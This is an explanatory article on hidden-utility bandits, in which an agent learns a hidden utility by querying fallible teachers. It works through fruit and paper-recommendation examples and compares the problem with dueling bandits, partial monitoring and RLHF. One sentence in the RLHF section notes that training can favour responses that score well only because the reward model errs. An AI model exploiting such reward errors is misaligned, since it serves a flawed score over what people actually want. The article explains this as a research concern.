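# Hidden-utility bandits: maximising a utility that can only be learned from a teacher's comparisons

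## The problem: seeing outputs but not their utility

A hidden-utility bandit is a decision problem in which an agent, usually a computer program, repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and tries to get the best outputs. After each choice it sees the output but not its utility, meaning how good the output is. To learn which outputs are better, it has to use some turns to ask a teacher to compare two of them, and it earns no utility on those turns. The problem comes from reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates its goal from people's judgements. Researchers use reward learning because a goal is often hard to write as a formula, and a slightly wrong formula can reward the wrong behaviour.

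### Two kinds of fruit

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an agent that has two sources of fruit. A preprint of the same work, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), describes the sources as vending machines and the two available teachers as human taste-testers. An apple is worth 8 and a banana is worth 2, but the agent cannot observe either value.

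On the first turn the agent tries the first machine, sees an apple and earns a utility of 8. On the second turn it tries the other machine, sees a banana and earns 2. It now knows something about what the machines dispense, but it can't see the utilities, so it has no grounds for preferring either machine. On the third turn it gives up its chance of fruit to ask the more expert taste-tester which fruit is better. The expert picks the apple, and from the fourth turn the agent uses the first machine.

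Suppose each machine always dispenses the same fruit. Over ten turns the agent earns 8 + 2 + 0 + (7 × 8) = 66. An agent that tried both machines once and then chose at random for the other eight turns, without asking the teacher, would expect to earn 10 + (8 × 5) = 50. Asking the question uses a turn but raises the expected total by 16.

Each option is an *arm*, and choosing it is *pulling* it, terms that come from the slot machines bandit problems are named after. Pulling an arm produces an *output* (Freedman and colleagues write "item"). The output's *hidden utility* is a number measuring how good it is, which the agent earns but doesn't see. A *teacher* is any source, human or not, that can say which of two outputs is better, with some chance of error. A *query* is a turn the agent spends on one such comparison. The agent forgoes the utility it would have earned by pulling an arm that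 turn, and some teachers also charge a *query fee*. The taste-tester in the example charges no fee.

*Regret* measures how far an agent falls short. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), a paper on ordinary bandits, describes it as the amount lost by not playing the best arm at each step. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes it, for T turns, as

Regret(T) = Σ [ r(Y_t(a\*)) − r(Y_t(a_t)) ],

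where a\* is the best arm, a_t is the arm the agent actually chose on turn t, Y is the outcome and r is the reward for that outcome. An agent that used the apple machine for all ten turns would earn 80, so the agent in the example has a regret of 14. It lost 6 by trying the banana and 8 by asking its question.

That way of counting treats every query only as a loss, even though the agent would have done worse without it. Freedman and colleagues therefore argue that an all-knowing agent that always pulls the best arm is the wrong benchmark here. They prefer to compare with the best possible plan for an agent that starts out equally ignorant, which would include some queries.

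### The definition, part by part

A hidden-utility bandit, or HUB, has seven components. Freedman and colleagues write them as a tuple ⟨I, U, C, β, F, Q, γ⟩:

- I is a finite set of N outputs, such as {apple, banana}.
- U is the utility function. It assigns each output a number between a lowest value u_min and a highest value u_max.
- C is a set of K arms. Arm k has a fixed probability distribution D_k over the outputs, so that D_k(i) is the chance that a pull of arm k produces output i.
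- β is a list of M rationality parameters, one for each teacher. A teacher with β = 0 answers by coin toss, and larger values mean fewer errors.
- F is a list of M query fees, again one for each teacher.
- Q is the query profile, which gives the probability that any particular pair of outputs comes up when the agent asks for a comparison.
- γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later earnings count for less.

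The agent knows which outputs and arms exist, how reliable each teacher is and how much it charges, how pairs of outputs come up for comparison, and the discount factor. It does not know the utility function or the arms' distributions over outputs. On every turn it takes exactly one action, which determines both what it sees and what it earns.

| Action | What the agent observes | What the agent receives |
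|---|---|---|
| Pull arm k | One output i, at random from D_k | The utility U(i), unseen |
| Query teacher m | A pair of outputs (i, j) and the teacher's choice between them | Minus the fee f_m |

The published definitions are inconsistent about the sign of the fee. The definition of the HUB adds the fee to the agent's earnings, while the version that Freedman and colleagues give their planning algorithm subtracts it, and some of their worked examples list fees as negative numbers. The fee is clearly meant to lower the total.

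The long-run value of arm k is its expected utility, Σ U(i) D_k(i), the utility of each output weighted by how often the arm produces it. Pulling the arm improves the agent's estimate of D_k but not of U, because the agent sees only the output. To learn about U, it has to query the teacher, and the answers contain no information about D_k. After a thousand pulls, an agent might be quite sure that a machine dispenses apples nine times in ten and still have no idea whether apples are any good. It can't see its running total of utility either, because it could work out the utility of each output from changes in the total.

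The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted earnings, E[Σ γ^t u_t], where u_t is what it receives on turn t. This is close to the standard goal of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states that goal as choosing a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Discounting multiplies the earnings of turn t by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, an apple a hundred turns from now counts for about 2.9 instead of 8. A low discount factor makes asking less worthwhile, because a question reduces earnings immediately, while its benefit is spread over many later turns.

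### How a teacher answers

If teachers never erred, the agent could take each answer as fact. A HUB assumes instead that a teacher's mistakes follow a known pattern. Write Δ = U(i) − U(j) for the *utility gap* between the two outputs. A teacher with rationality parameter β picks i over j with probability

Pr(i over j) = exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by exp(βU(i)) gives the second, which depends on the utilities only through their gap Δ. Adding 100 to the utility of every output would therefore not change the probability of any answer from the teacher. Since β and Δ appear only as a product, a careless teacher facing an easy comparison can be as accurate as a careful teacher facing a hard one.

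| Rationality β | Chance of picking the better output, Δ = 1 | Chance of picking the better output, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.5075 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 50 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At β = 0.01 the teacher chooses almost at random. At β = 1 it makes about one mistake in twenty when the gap is 3, and more than one in four when the gap is 1. At β = 50 and a gap of 3, the chance of a mistake is below one in 10^65.

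Reward-learning researchers call a teacher of this kind Boltzmann-rational. Statisticians know the rule as the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, so some authors call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Its usual form gives each item i a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). Setting π_i = exp(βU(i)) gives the teacher's rule.

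One consequence is that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If three outputs are worth 8, 5 and 1 and the teacher has β = 1, the odds that the teacher picks the first over the second are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the odds for the second over the third are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The odds for the first over the third must then be the product, e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. I. J. Good derived the whole model from this property in 1955.

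One alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits in practice. Freedman and colleagues use the logistic rule because it is the dominant model in reward learning and because it reflects the important fact that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. They don't claim that it captures everything about human judgement.

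### Belief and Bayes' rule

An agent that receives fallible answers needs some way to add them up. A HUB agent can do this by keeping a *belief*, a probability distribution over everything it does not know. For each utility function and each set of arm distributions that might be the true one, the belief records how likely the agent currently thinks it is. Bayes' rule revises the belief after each observation:

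new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the observation if the hypothesis were true.

∝ means "is proportional to", and the agent rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives this update for a single comparison, where the teacher's choice rule gives the probability of the answer.

In the fruit example, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that apples are worth 8 and bananas 2, or the reverse, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The teacher has β = 0.5, so βΔ = 3 and the teacher is right 95.3% of the time. If the teacher picks the apple, the agent's belief that apples are better rises from 0.5 to 0.953. It rises to 0.9975 if a second answer also favours the apple. If the second answer favours the banana instead, the belief returns to 0.5, and the agent has used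 two turns without learning which fruit is better.

### Recommending papers

When each machine dispenses one kind of fruit, the agent needs only a ranking of the fruits. Freedman and colleagues run most of their tests on a second example, in which a ranking is not enough.

A recommender system serves a PhD student who wants to read papers from artificial intelligence conferences. The outputs are three types of paper, and the hidden utility of each type is its relevance to the student's research: 8 for Application papers, 5 for Benchmark papers and 1 for Theory papers. The arms are three conferences, ICLR, ICML and AAAI, each with its own mix of the three types. Every day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. If it recommends a conference, the student gets a random paper from it, and the system earns that paper's relevance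 score without seeing the score. Professor 1 has β = 0 and answers at random, Professor 2 has β = 0.01, and Professor 3 has β = 50. None of them charges a fee, but the student gets no paper on a day when the system asks a question. Freedman and colleagues chose the relevance scores and conference mixes arbitrarily to illustrate the problem, so they don't describe real conferences.

At ICLR, 80% of the papers are Application papers and 20% are Theory papers, so the expected utility is (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 1) = 6.6. ICML has 20% Application papers and 80% Benchmark papers, so its expected utility is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 5) = 5.6. AAAI's is 3.2. A system that knew all this would do best to recommend ICLR every day. Compared with that policy, the system loses an expected 1.0 of utility on a day it recommends ICML, 3.4 on a day it recommends AAAI, and the full 6.6 on a day it questions a professor.

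Suppose the relevance of Application papers is an unknown number a, and the other two scores stay fixed. ICLR is then worth 0.8a + 0.2 and ICML is worth 0.2a + 4. These are equal when 0.6a = 3.8, or a ≈ 6.33. If Application papers are worth 8, the system should recommend ICLR. If they are worth 6, it should recommend ICML, which is worth 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0. The ranking of the paper types is the same in both cases, with Application first, Benchmark second and Theory last. So a system that has learned both the ranking and the conference mixes perfectly still cannot determine which conference to recommend.

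What it needs is the relative size of the gaps. The expected utility of ICLR minus that of ICML works out as

0.6 × (Application − Benchmark) − 0.2 × (Benchmark − Theory),

so ICLR wins exactly when the gap between Application and Benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between Benchmark and Theory papers. With the true scores the gaps are 3 and 4, and ICLR wins comfortably. At a = 6 they are 1 and 4, and it loses.

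As a result, a less reliable professor can teach the system more about the size of the gap. Professor 3 almost always picks Application over Benchmark papers, whether the gap is 3 (a = 8) or 1 (a = 6), so a system that starts out undecided between the two values stays undecided however often it asks. A less reliable professor makes mistakes more often when the gap is smaller, so their answers help distinguish the two cases. For example, a professor with β = 1 would wrongly prefer the Benchmark paper 5% of the time if a were 8 and 27% of the time if a were 6. If this professor picks the Application paper, the system's belief in a = 8 rises from 50% to 57%. If the professor picks the Benchmark paper, it drops to 15%, because that mistake is much more likely when the gap is small.

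Freedman and colleagues make this point about their own example, remarking that querying the noisy Professor 2 will sometimes be more informative than querying the far more rational Professor 3. They are right in principle, but with β = 0.01, Professor 2's answers carry very little information about the size of the gap. Professor 2 prefers Application to Benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. One answer moves a system undecided between those two gaps by about a quarter of a percentage point, and it would take roughly ten thousand answers on that pair for the sampling error in the observed frequency to shrink to the size of the difference. A professor whose rationality fell between Professor 2's and Professor 3's would be much more useful than either, but the example does not include one.

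### Where the formalism came from, and what it assumes

The HUB grew out of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Barnett and colleagues presented its forerunner at a workshop on AI safety in February 2023. Their learner also faces several teachers of differing reliability, updates a belief by Bayes' rule and chooses whom to ask. But there are no arms to pull and no fees for asking. The learner asks a question at every step until its belief has narrowed enough, so it never has to decide whether a question is worth asking.

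Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato, Kyle Wray and Stuart Russell added the arms, the fees and the need to earn utility while learning in their 2023 preprint. Freedman presented the work at Stanford the following spring. CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), a short notice of the talk, describes the HUB as a variant of the multi-armed bandit problem. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026. Both versions also present active teacher selection, a planning algorithm that decides when to query a teacher and which one to query.

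Among other simplifications, the HUB assumes that all teachers share one utility function, so any disagreement between them counts as error rather than a difference in taste. The model therefore can't represent two taste-testers who like different fruit. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's values differ and leave the question of how to combine them to social choice theory, the study of how groups reach joint decisions.

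The agent also knows each teacher's β from the start. This is a strong assumption, because the answers depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. Freedman and colleagues offer a way to estimate β from comparisons when the agent doesn't know it.

The agent chooses the teacher, but the query profile determines which pair the teacher compares, and in the published work it does so at random. If all three pairs of paper types are equally likely, only one query in three compares Application papers with Benchmark papers directly. Freedman and colleagues kept the queries random to study the choice of teacher by itself, and they note that a cleverer query profile would fit the same definition.

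Finally, the problem has to be small. There are few outputs, and in the paper-recommendation tests both the utilities and the arm distributions are limited to certain discrete values, which keeps the agent's belief manageable. Freedman and colleagues chose this setup so that approximation errors would not affect the comparison between ways of selecting teachers. But it does not scale well. An agent that allows ten possible values for each output must track 1,000 candidate utility functions for three outputs, and 10^20 for twenty.

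## How it differs from multi-armed and dueling bandits

The hidden-utility bandit is closely related to the ordinary multi-armed bandit, which researchers have studied since 1952, and to the dueling bandit, which also hides utilities from the agent. The table compares a single turn of each.

| Problem | What the agent chooses | What it earns | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | One arm | The arm's reward | The same reward |
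| Dueling bandit | Two arms | The average utility of the two | Which arm won |
| HUB, pulling | One arm | The utility of the output | The output |
| HUB, asking | One teacher | Minus the query fee | Two outputs and the teacher's choice |

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, the agent observes its reward. In a dueling bandit, it doesn't, but every turn can still provide some evidence about which arms are better. In a hidden-utility bandit (HUB), the agent gets evidence about utility only on turns when it earns none.

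### Why standard bandit rules cannot run

The best-known rule for ordinary bandits is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. On every turn the agent computes an index for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest one. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, write the index of arm k on turn t as

μ̂_k + √( (α + 2) ln t / (2n_k) ),

where μ̂_k is the average of the rewards observed from arm k, n_k is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and α is a positive number that sets the level of caution. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after 110 turns one arm has averaged 0.7 over 100 pulls and another has averaged 0.6 over 10 pulls. With α = 1 the bonuses are 0.27 and 0.84, so the indices are 0.97 and 1.44, and the agent tries the second arm again.

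This rule performs well because the bonus shrinks as the average becomes more accurate. The shortfall g_k of arm k is the expected utility of the best arm minus that of arm k, and H is the sum of 1/g_k over all arms except the best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of UCB after T turns is at most 2(α + 2)H ln T plus a constant. Doubling T therefore adds only a fixed amount to this bound.

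A HUB agent can compute the bonus but not the average. After fifty visits to ICLR, the paper recommender from the earlier example might have seen forty Application papers and ten Theory papers, but it would have no numbers to average. If it used the bonus alone, it would always pull the arm it had pulled least, so it would rotate through the conferences forever. Its average relevance would be 5.13 a day, compared with 6.6 if it recommended ICLR every day.

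If the recommender put its own estimates of the utilities into the average, the bonus would not account for errors in those estimates. The bonus shrinks with every pull, but more visits to ICLR do not reduce an error in the estimated utility of Application papers. After a thousand pulls, the bonus would be small and the index could still be highest for the wrong conference.

### Whether the HUB generalises the ordinary bandit

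Freedman and colleagues state that the HUB strictly generalises the ordinary bandit, meaning that every ordinary bandit is a HUB but not every HUB is an ordinary bandit. An ordinary bandit is a HUB in which the agent already knows the utility of every output. If the agent knows that an apple is worth 8 and a banana 2, then seeing an apple is the same as observing a reward of 8. It has no reason to query a teacher, and it can run UCB once it rescales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Under the formal definition, the agent can't observe the utility function, but its initial belief can still put all the probability on one function.

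The claim therefore holds, with a small technical limit. A HUB has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can take only finitely many values. It can represent a bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1, but can only approximate one whose rewards follow a normal distribution.

Replacing this knowledge with a flawless teacher would not always produce an ordinary bandit, because the teacher's answers give only a ranking of the outputs. A ranking is enough when there are two outputs, since the best arm is the one that produces the better output most often. One reliable answer therefore turns the fruit problem into an ordinary bandit whose rewards are "better fruit" and "worse fruit". With three outputs, the best arm may also depend on how much better one output is than another, as in the choice between ICLR and ICML.

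Because HUBs include ordinary bandits, limits on what any algorithm can achieve in an ordinary bandit also apply to HUBs in the worst case. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, report that the best achievable worst-case regret in a bandit with K arms grows in proportion to √(KT). The guarantees for UCB don't carry over to HUBs, because UCB needs to observe rewards.

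### Dueling bandits: earning from two arms and seeing which wins

Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the dueling bandit in 2009. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field and uses the name for any bandit in which the agent learns by comparing pairs of arms. The most general form has no utilities, only a probability for each pair that one arm beats the other, and preferences can be cyclic, with A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C, and C likely to beat A.

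Ailon and colleagues study a version with utilities, which makes it closer to the HUB. On every turn the agent picks a left arm and a right arm, which yield random utilities u and v, both between 0 and 1. The agent earns (u + v)/2 but observes only which arm won.

Their example is a search engine that merges the results of two ranking methods into one page. The user's experience depends on both rankings, but the engine records only the user's clicks and uses them to infer which ranking the user preferred.

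The regret on each turn is the expected utility of the best arm minus (u + v)/2. An agent that plays the best arm against itself has an expected regret of zero, but it learns nothing from the comparison because each side is equally likely to win.

The link function is the rule that turns the two utilities into a chance of winning. Ailon and colleagues mostly use a linear one:

Pr(right arm wins) = (1 + v − u)/2.

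Now keep the left arm fixed and let m be its mean utility. If the right arm has mean utility μ_k, its chance of winning, averaged over the random utilities, is

(1 + μ_k − m)/2.

A right arm's chance of winning a duel is a linear function of its mean μ_k, with a slope of one half. The agent doesn't know m, but m shifts every right arm's chance by the same amount. If m is 0.5, right arms with means of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 win 65%, 55% and 35% of their duels. The agent can therefore treat each win as a reward of 1 and each loss as a reward of 0. On average, these rewards put the right arms in the correct order and halve every gap between them. An algorithm such as UCB can use them without modification.

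The teachers in a HUB follow a logistic curve instead, so the arm that wins most often is not always the best. If Professor 3, whose β is 50, compared a random ICLR paper with a random ICML paper, the ICLR paper would win 72% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If Application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICML would be the better conference by 0.2, but the ICLR paper would still win 72% of the time. With a linear link and relevance scores divided by 8, the ICLR paper would win 56% of the time when Application papers are worth 8 and 49% when they are worth 6, so the better conference would win more often in both cases.

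### Three ways to reuse an ordinary bandit algorithm

Ailon and colleagues use this fact to build dueling algorithms out of ordinary ones, which they treat as black boxes that output an arm to play and then accept a reward. They must still choose the left arm so that its mean utility stays stable, because otherwise the rewards would not be comparable.

Their first method, Doubler, divides time into epochs that double in length. A bandit algorithm, reset at the start of each epoch, picks the right arm of each pair and receives a reward of 1 if that arm wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. Doubler draws the left arm at random from the list of right arms played in the previous epoch, so the distribution of left arms stays fixed within an epoch. The left arm's expected regret per turn equals the right arm's average regret in the previous epoch, so the left arm improves as the right arm does.

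Doubler also works with infinitely many arms, provided the black box can handle them. When the black box has logarithmic regret, Doubler adds a factor of log T, so with UCB its regret is of order H(log T)² instead of H log T. If the black box's regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler's grows at the same rate. Doubler may also have to store a list of past choices that grows in proportion to T.

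MultiSBM avoids the extra logarithm when the number of arms is finite. It keeps K copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each possible left arm. The right arm from one turn becomes the left arm on the next, and the copy for that left arm chooses the new right arm. The left arm is the same every time a given copy runs, so that copy's rewards have a stable baseline.

Ailon and colleagues prove that the part of the regret that grows with ln T is only of order H ln T, as for UCB in an ordinary bandit, whereas a simple bound would make the regret K times that of a single copy. When the copies pick good right arms, the best arm is more often on the left on the next turn, so its copy soon makes most of the choices. The proof requires a black box that very rarely overplays a bad arm, and UCB with a slightly larger bonus meets that condition.

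The bound also contains a term of order H × K ln K. Ignoring constants, this term is larger than H ln T until T exceeds K^K, which is about 47,000 turns for six arms and about 10^26 for twenty. *Factored Bandits* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) makes the same criticism of earlier bounds for utility-based dueling bandits. It gives an algorithm whose regret is of order H log T plus a term of order K, so the logarithmic part dominates much sooner.

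The third method, Sparring, is the simplest. One bandit algorithm picks the left arm and another picks the right. The algorithm whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0.

Ailon and colleagues tested all three methods against two specialised dueling algorithms, with six arms and up to 32,000 turns. They combined five sets of utilities with three link functions and added a sixteenth case based on data from a real search engine. Sparring had the lowest regret in every case, averaged over 400 runs. One of the link functions was logistic, but expected utilities differed by at most 0.6, and their logistic curve is almost straight over that range. We can therefore learn little from these tests about a link as sharply curved as Professor 3's.

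Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound that explained Sparring's results. They conjectured that its regret is at most about the combined regret of the two algorithms inside it. This is hard to prove because each algorithm's chance of winning depends on what the other one plays, so the baseline keeps changing. They worried that the two might get stuck together on poor arms.

*Tsallis-INF* (2018), also by Zimmert and Seldin, presents a bandit algorithm that tolerates moving baselines. It shows that when both sides run this algorithm and there is a single best arm, Sparring's regret is of order H log T. If an adversary changes the utilities from turn to turn, the regret is still at most of order √(KT).

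Zimmert and Seldin also simulated an ordinary bandit whose baseline shifted while the gaps between arms stayed fixed. UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard rule, had almost linear regret, meaning they kept losing nearly as much per turn as at the start. This is a reason not to use them in Sparring, but it doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the baseline followed a preset schedule rather than depending on a second learning algorithm's choices.

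### Results for curved links

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, extend the two-player method to dueling bandits with no utilities or link function. They assume only that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. The expected regret is then half the sum of the two players' regrets. Running Tsallis-INF for both players gives logarithmic regret, and its dependence on the number of arms and the gaps between them is the best possible up to constant factors.

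But this regret measures lost chances of winning, not lost utility. When Application papers are worth 6 and Professor 3 judges the duels, ICLR beats ICML 72% of the time and AAAI 78% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. An algorithm that settled on ICLR would have zero regret by this measure, but ICLR would be the wrong arm for a HUB agent because it yields 0.2 less utility a day than ICML.

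Other researchers keep the utilities and assume a known curved link. Their bounds usually depend on κ, the smallest slope of the link over the possible utility gaps. Where the link is nearly flat, a large change in the gap barely changes the answers. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) gives a regret bound that grows as d√T/κ, among other factors, where d is the number of features that describe an arm. For a logistic link with β = 1, the slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0009 at a gap of 7, the gap between Application and Theory papers, so 1/κ is about 1,100 over that range.

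*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) improves on this. The factor multiplying √T in its bound depends on the slope at a smaller gap, and the slope at the largest gap appears only in a separate term. This suits duels because an agent that has learned a lot mostly plays good arms against each other, and the gaps between them are small. A HUB agent would not get the same benefit, at least with the random query profile that Freedman and colleagues use, because a third of its questions would still compare Application papers with Theory papers, no matter how sure it was of the answer.

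### What a query costs, and what it teaches

A duel earns utility while it provides information. If the recommender could play ICLR against ICML in a duel, it would earn an average of 6.1, which is 0.5 less than it would earn by recommending ICLR. A query earns nothing, so it loses the full 6.6. Duels also lose less utility as the agent learns, because it can compare arms that are all close to the best. A query loses more, if anything, because the agent gets better at choosing the arm it could have pulled instead.

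A HUB agent can't avoid this by running its own duels. It would have to pull ICLR, then pull ICML, then ask a teacher to compare the two papers, which takes three turns and works only if the query profile happens to produce that pair. *Recycling History* (2025) studies a recommender that offers one item at a time and has the user compare it with an item from their own history, so the comparison doesn't take a separate turn.

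HUB queries have the advantage of comparing outputs instead of arms. An answer about Application and Benchmark papers improves the agent's estimate of every conference that publishes either type. With 100 conferences and three types of paper, the agent has only three pairs to ask about, whereas a dueling bandit with 100 arms has 4,950 pairs of different arms. When a new conference appears, the agent has to sample it to learn its mix of papers, but needs no new information about utilities.

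Dueling bandits can also share information between arms, but only by assuming some relationship between them. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* uses the arms' features. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) assumes that nearby arms have similar utilities, so a duel also gives information about the neighbours. In a HUB, the agent observes the relationship directly because it sees different arms produce the same type of output, as in bandits whose outputs are lists of measurements.

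### Partial monitoring: how much regret is unavoidable

Partial monitoring is a general framework for problems in which the agent's feedback is separate from its reward. Antonio Piccolboni and Christian Schindelhauer introduced it in 2001. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (Gajane and Urvoy, 2015) describes such a problem with two tables. On every turn, the environment picks a situation and the agent picks an action. The first table gives what the agent earns for each combination of situation and action, and the second gives what it observes. The agent knows both tables but not the situation.

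In an ordinary bandit, the two tables are identical. In a dueling bandit, the first table contains the average gain of the two arms, and the second contains "win", "tie" or "loss".

Finite problems of this type fall into only four classes, according to how the best achievable worst-case regret grows with T, and Bartók and colleagues trace how researchers arrived at this result. The table applies the same criteria to HUB examples.

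| Class | Worst-case regret | What the agent can learn | A HUB of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | It has nothing to learn | One arm, with only positive utilities |
| Easy | About √T | It can compare two leading actions using actions that are about as good | Several arms, with all utilities known |
| Hard | About T^(2/3) | It can compare them only by using clearly worse actions | Unknown utilities and a fallible but useful teacher |
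| Hopeless | Proportional to T | It can't compare them at all | Unknown utilities and a teacher with β = 0 |

Local observability separates easy problems from hard ones. When two actions would be equally good in some borderline case, their difference is locally observable if the agent can work it out from the feedback of actions that are also optimal in that case. If the agent needs feedback from other actions, the difference is only globally observable.

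Gajane and Urvoy prove that dueling bandits are easy when each arm's gain is 0 or 1 and there are more than two arms. The gain from dueling arms i and k differs from the gain from dueling k and j by half the difference between the gains of i and j, which the agent can learn by playing i against j. If the first two duels are both optimal, then all three arms are equally good, so the agent gives up no gain by playing i against j. It gives up little if the first two duels are both nearly optimal.

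The fruit problem fails this test. The two machines are equally good when apples and bananas have the same utility. Only a query can reveal which fruit is better, but a query earns nothing, so it is always worse than getting a piece of fruit. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) similarly describes hard problems as those in which the agent must sacrifice a lot to get information.

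A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the agent asks n questions, losing a fixed amount of utility on each, and then pulls one arm for the rest of the T turns. Its estimate of the utility gap has an error of about 1/√n, so it may lose about T/√n by choosing the wrong arm. The total loss, roughly n + T/√n, is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and is then of the same order. Over a million turns, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

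The theorem doesn't strictly cover every HUB. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes to problems with linear rewards and feedback, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment can change from turn to turn. Neither setting includes a logistic teacher. But the T^(2/3) rate should still apply to the fruit problem, because the hardest cases have very small utility gaps, where the logistic curve is almost straight.

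A teacher who never makes mistakes can also make a HUB impossible to solve. Such a teacher gives the same answers whether Application papers are worth 6 or 8, so in at least one of those cases the recommender will keep losing utility at a constant rate.

These rates describe the worst case over all possible gaps, and regret grows much more slowly for a fixed gap. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that an agent can explore until its chance of picking the wrong arm is below 1/T, after which its expected further loss is at most a constant. For two arms whose expected utilities differ by g, this exploration takes on the order of (ln T)/g² comparisons. Each duel loses an amount proportional to g, so the total loss from duels is of order (ln T)/g. If each arm always produces one output, a HUB agent needs a similar number of queries, but each query loses a fixed amount c, so the total is of order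 c(ln T)/g². With g = 0.01 and c = 0.8, the HUB agent loses about 80 times as much, ignoring constants.

Regret growth rates are also less informative about a HUB than about an ordinary bandit because a HUB discounts later earnings. At γ = 0.99, everything after the first 500 turns carries less than 1% of the total weight, so the agent's result depends almost entirely on how it divides those early turns between pulling arms and asking the teacher. Freedman and colleagues treat this as a planning problem and test their algorithm in simulation, without deriving a finite-time regret bound.

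## How it differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also learns a goal from comparisons. Developers use it to train language models to give responses that people prefer. Like the hidden-utility bandit (HUB), it assumes that every output has a numerical value that nobody can observe, and that people's choices between outputs depend on this value. But an RLHF system usually finishes learning from people before anyone relies on its responses, so it doesn't have to choose between asking a question and using the turn for useful work.

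### The usual procedure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the three-stage procedure that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022. In the first stage, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it to imitate responses that people have written.

In the second stage they collect comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt, produced by one model or several, and picks the better one. In an example from the survey, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The person chose the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and includes a warning that political positions can change.

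The developers then fit a *reward model* r, which gives a score r(x, y) to response y for prompt x. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it to minimise the logistic loss

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ ln σ( r(x_i, w_i) − r(x_i, l_i) ),

where w_i is the winning response in comparison i, l_i is the losing one, n is the number of comparisons, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, that comparison contributes 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the loser 2 points higher, the comparison contributes 2.13.

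In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The model is now a policy π, which gives each response a probability π(y|x), and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

π_ref is the model from the end of the first stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the new policy's responses, and it measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. The positive number τ scales the penalty. Without the penalty, training may favour responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

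The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the starting model gives the better one 10% of the time, and its score is 2 points higher. The best policy gives the better response 45% of the time at τ = 1 and 86% of the time at τ = 0.5. Language models have far too many possible responses to calculate this policy directly, so developers approximate it, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, uses the same relationship between scores and probabilities to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

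### What changes in a hidden-utility bandit

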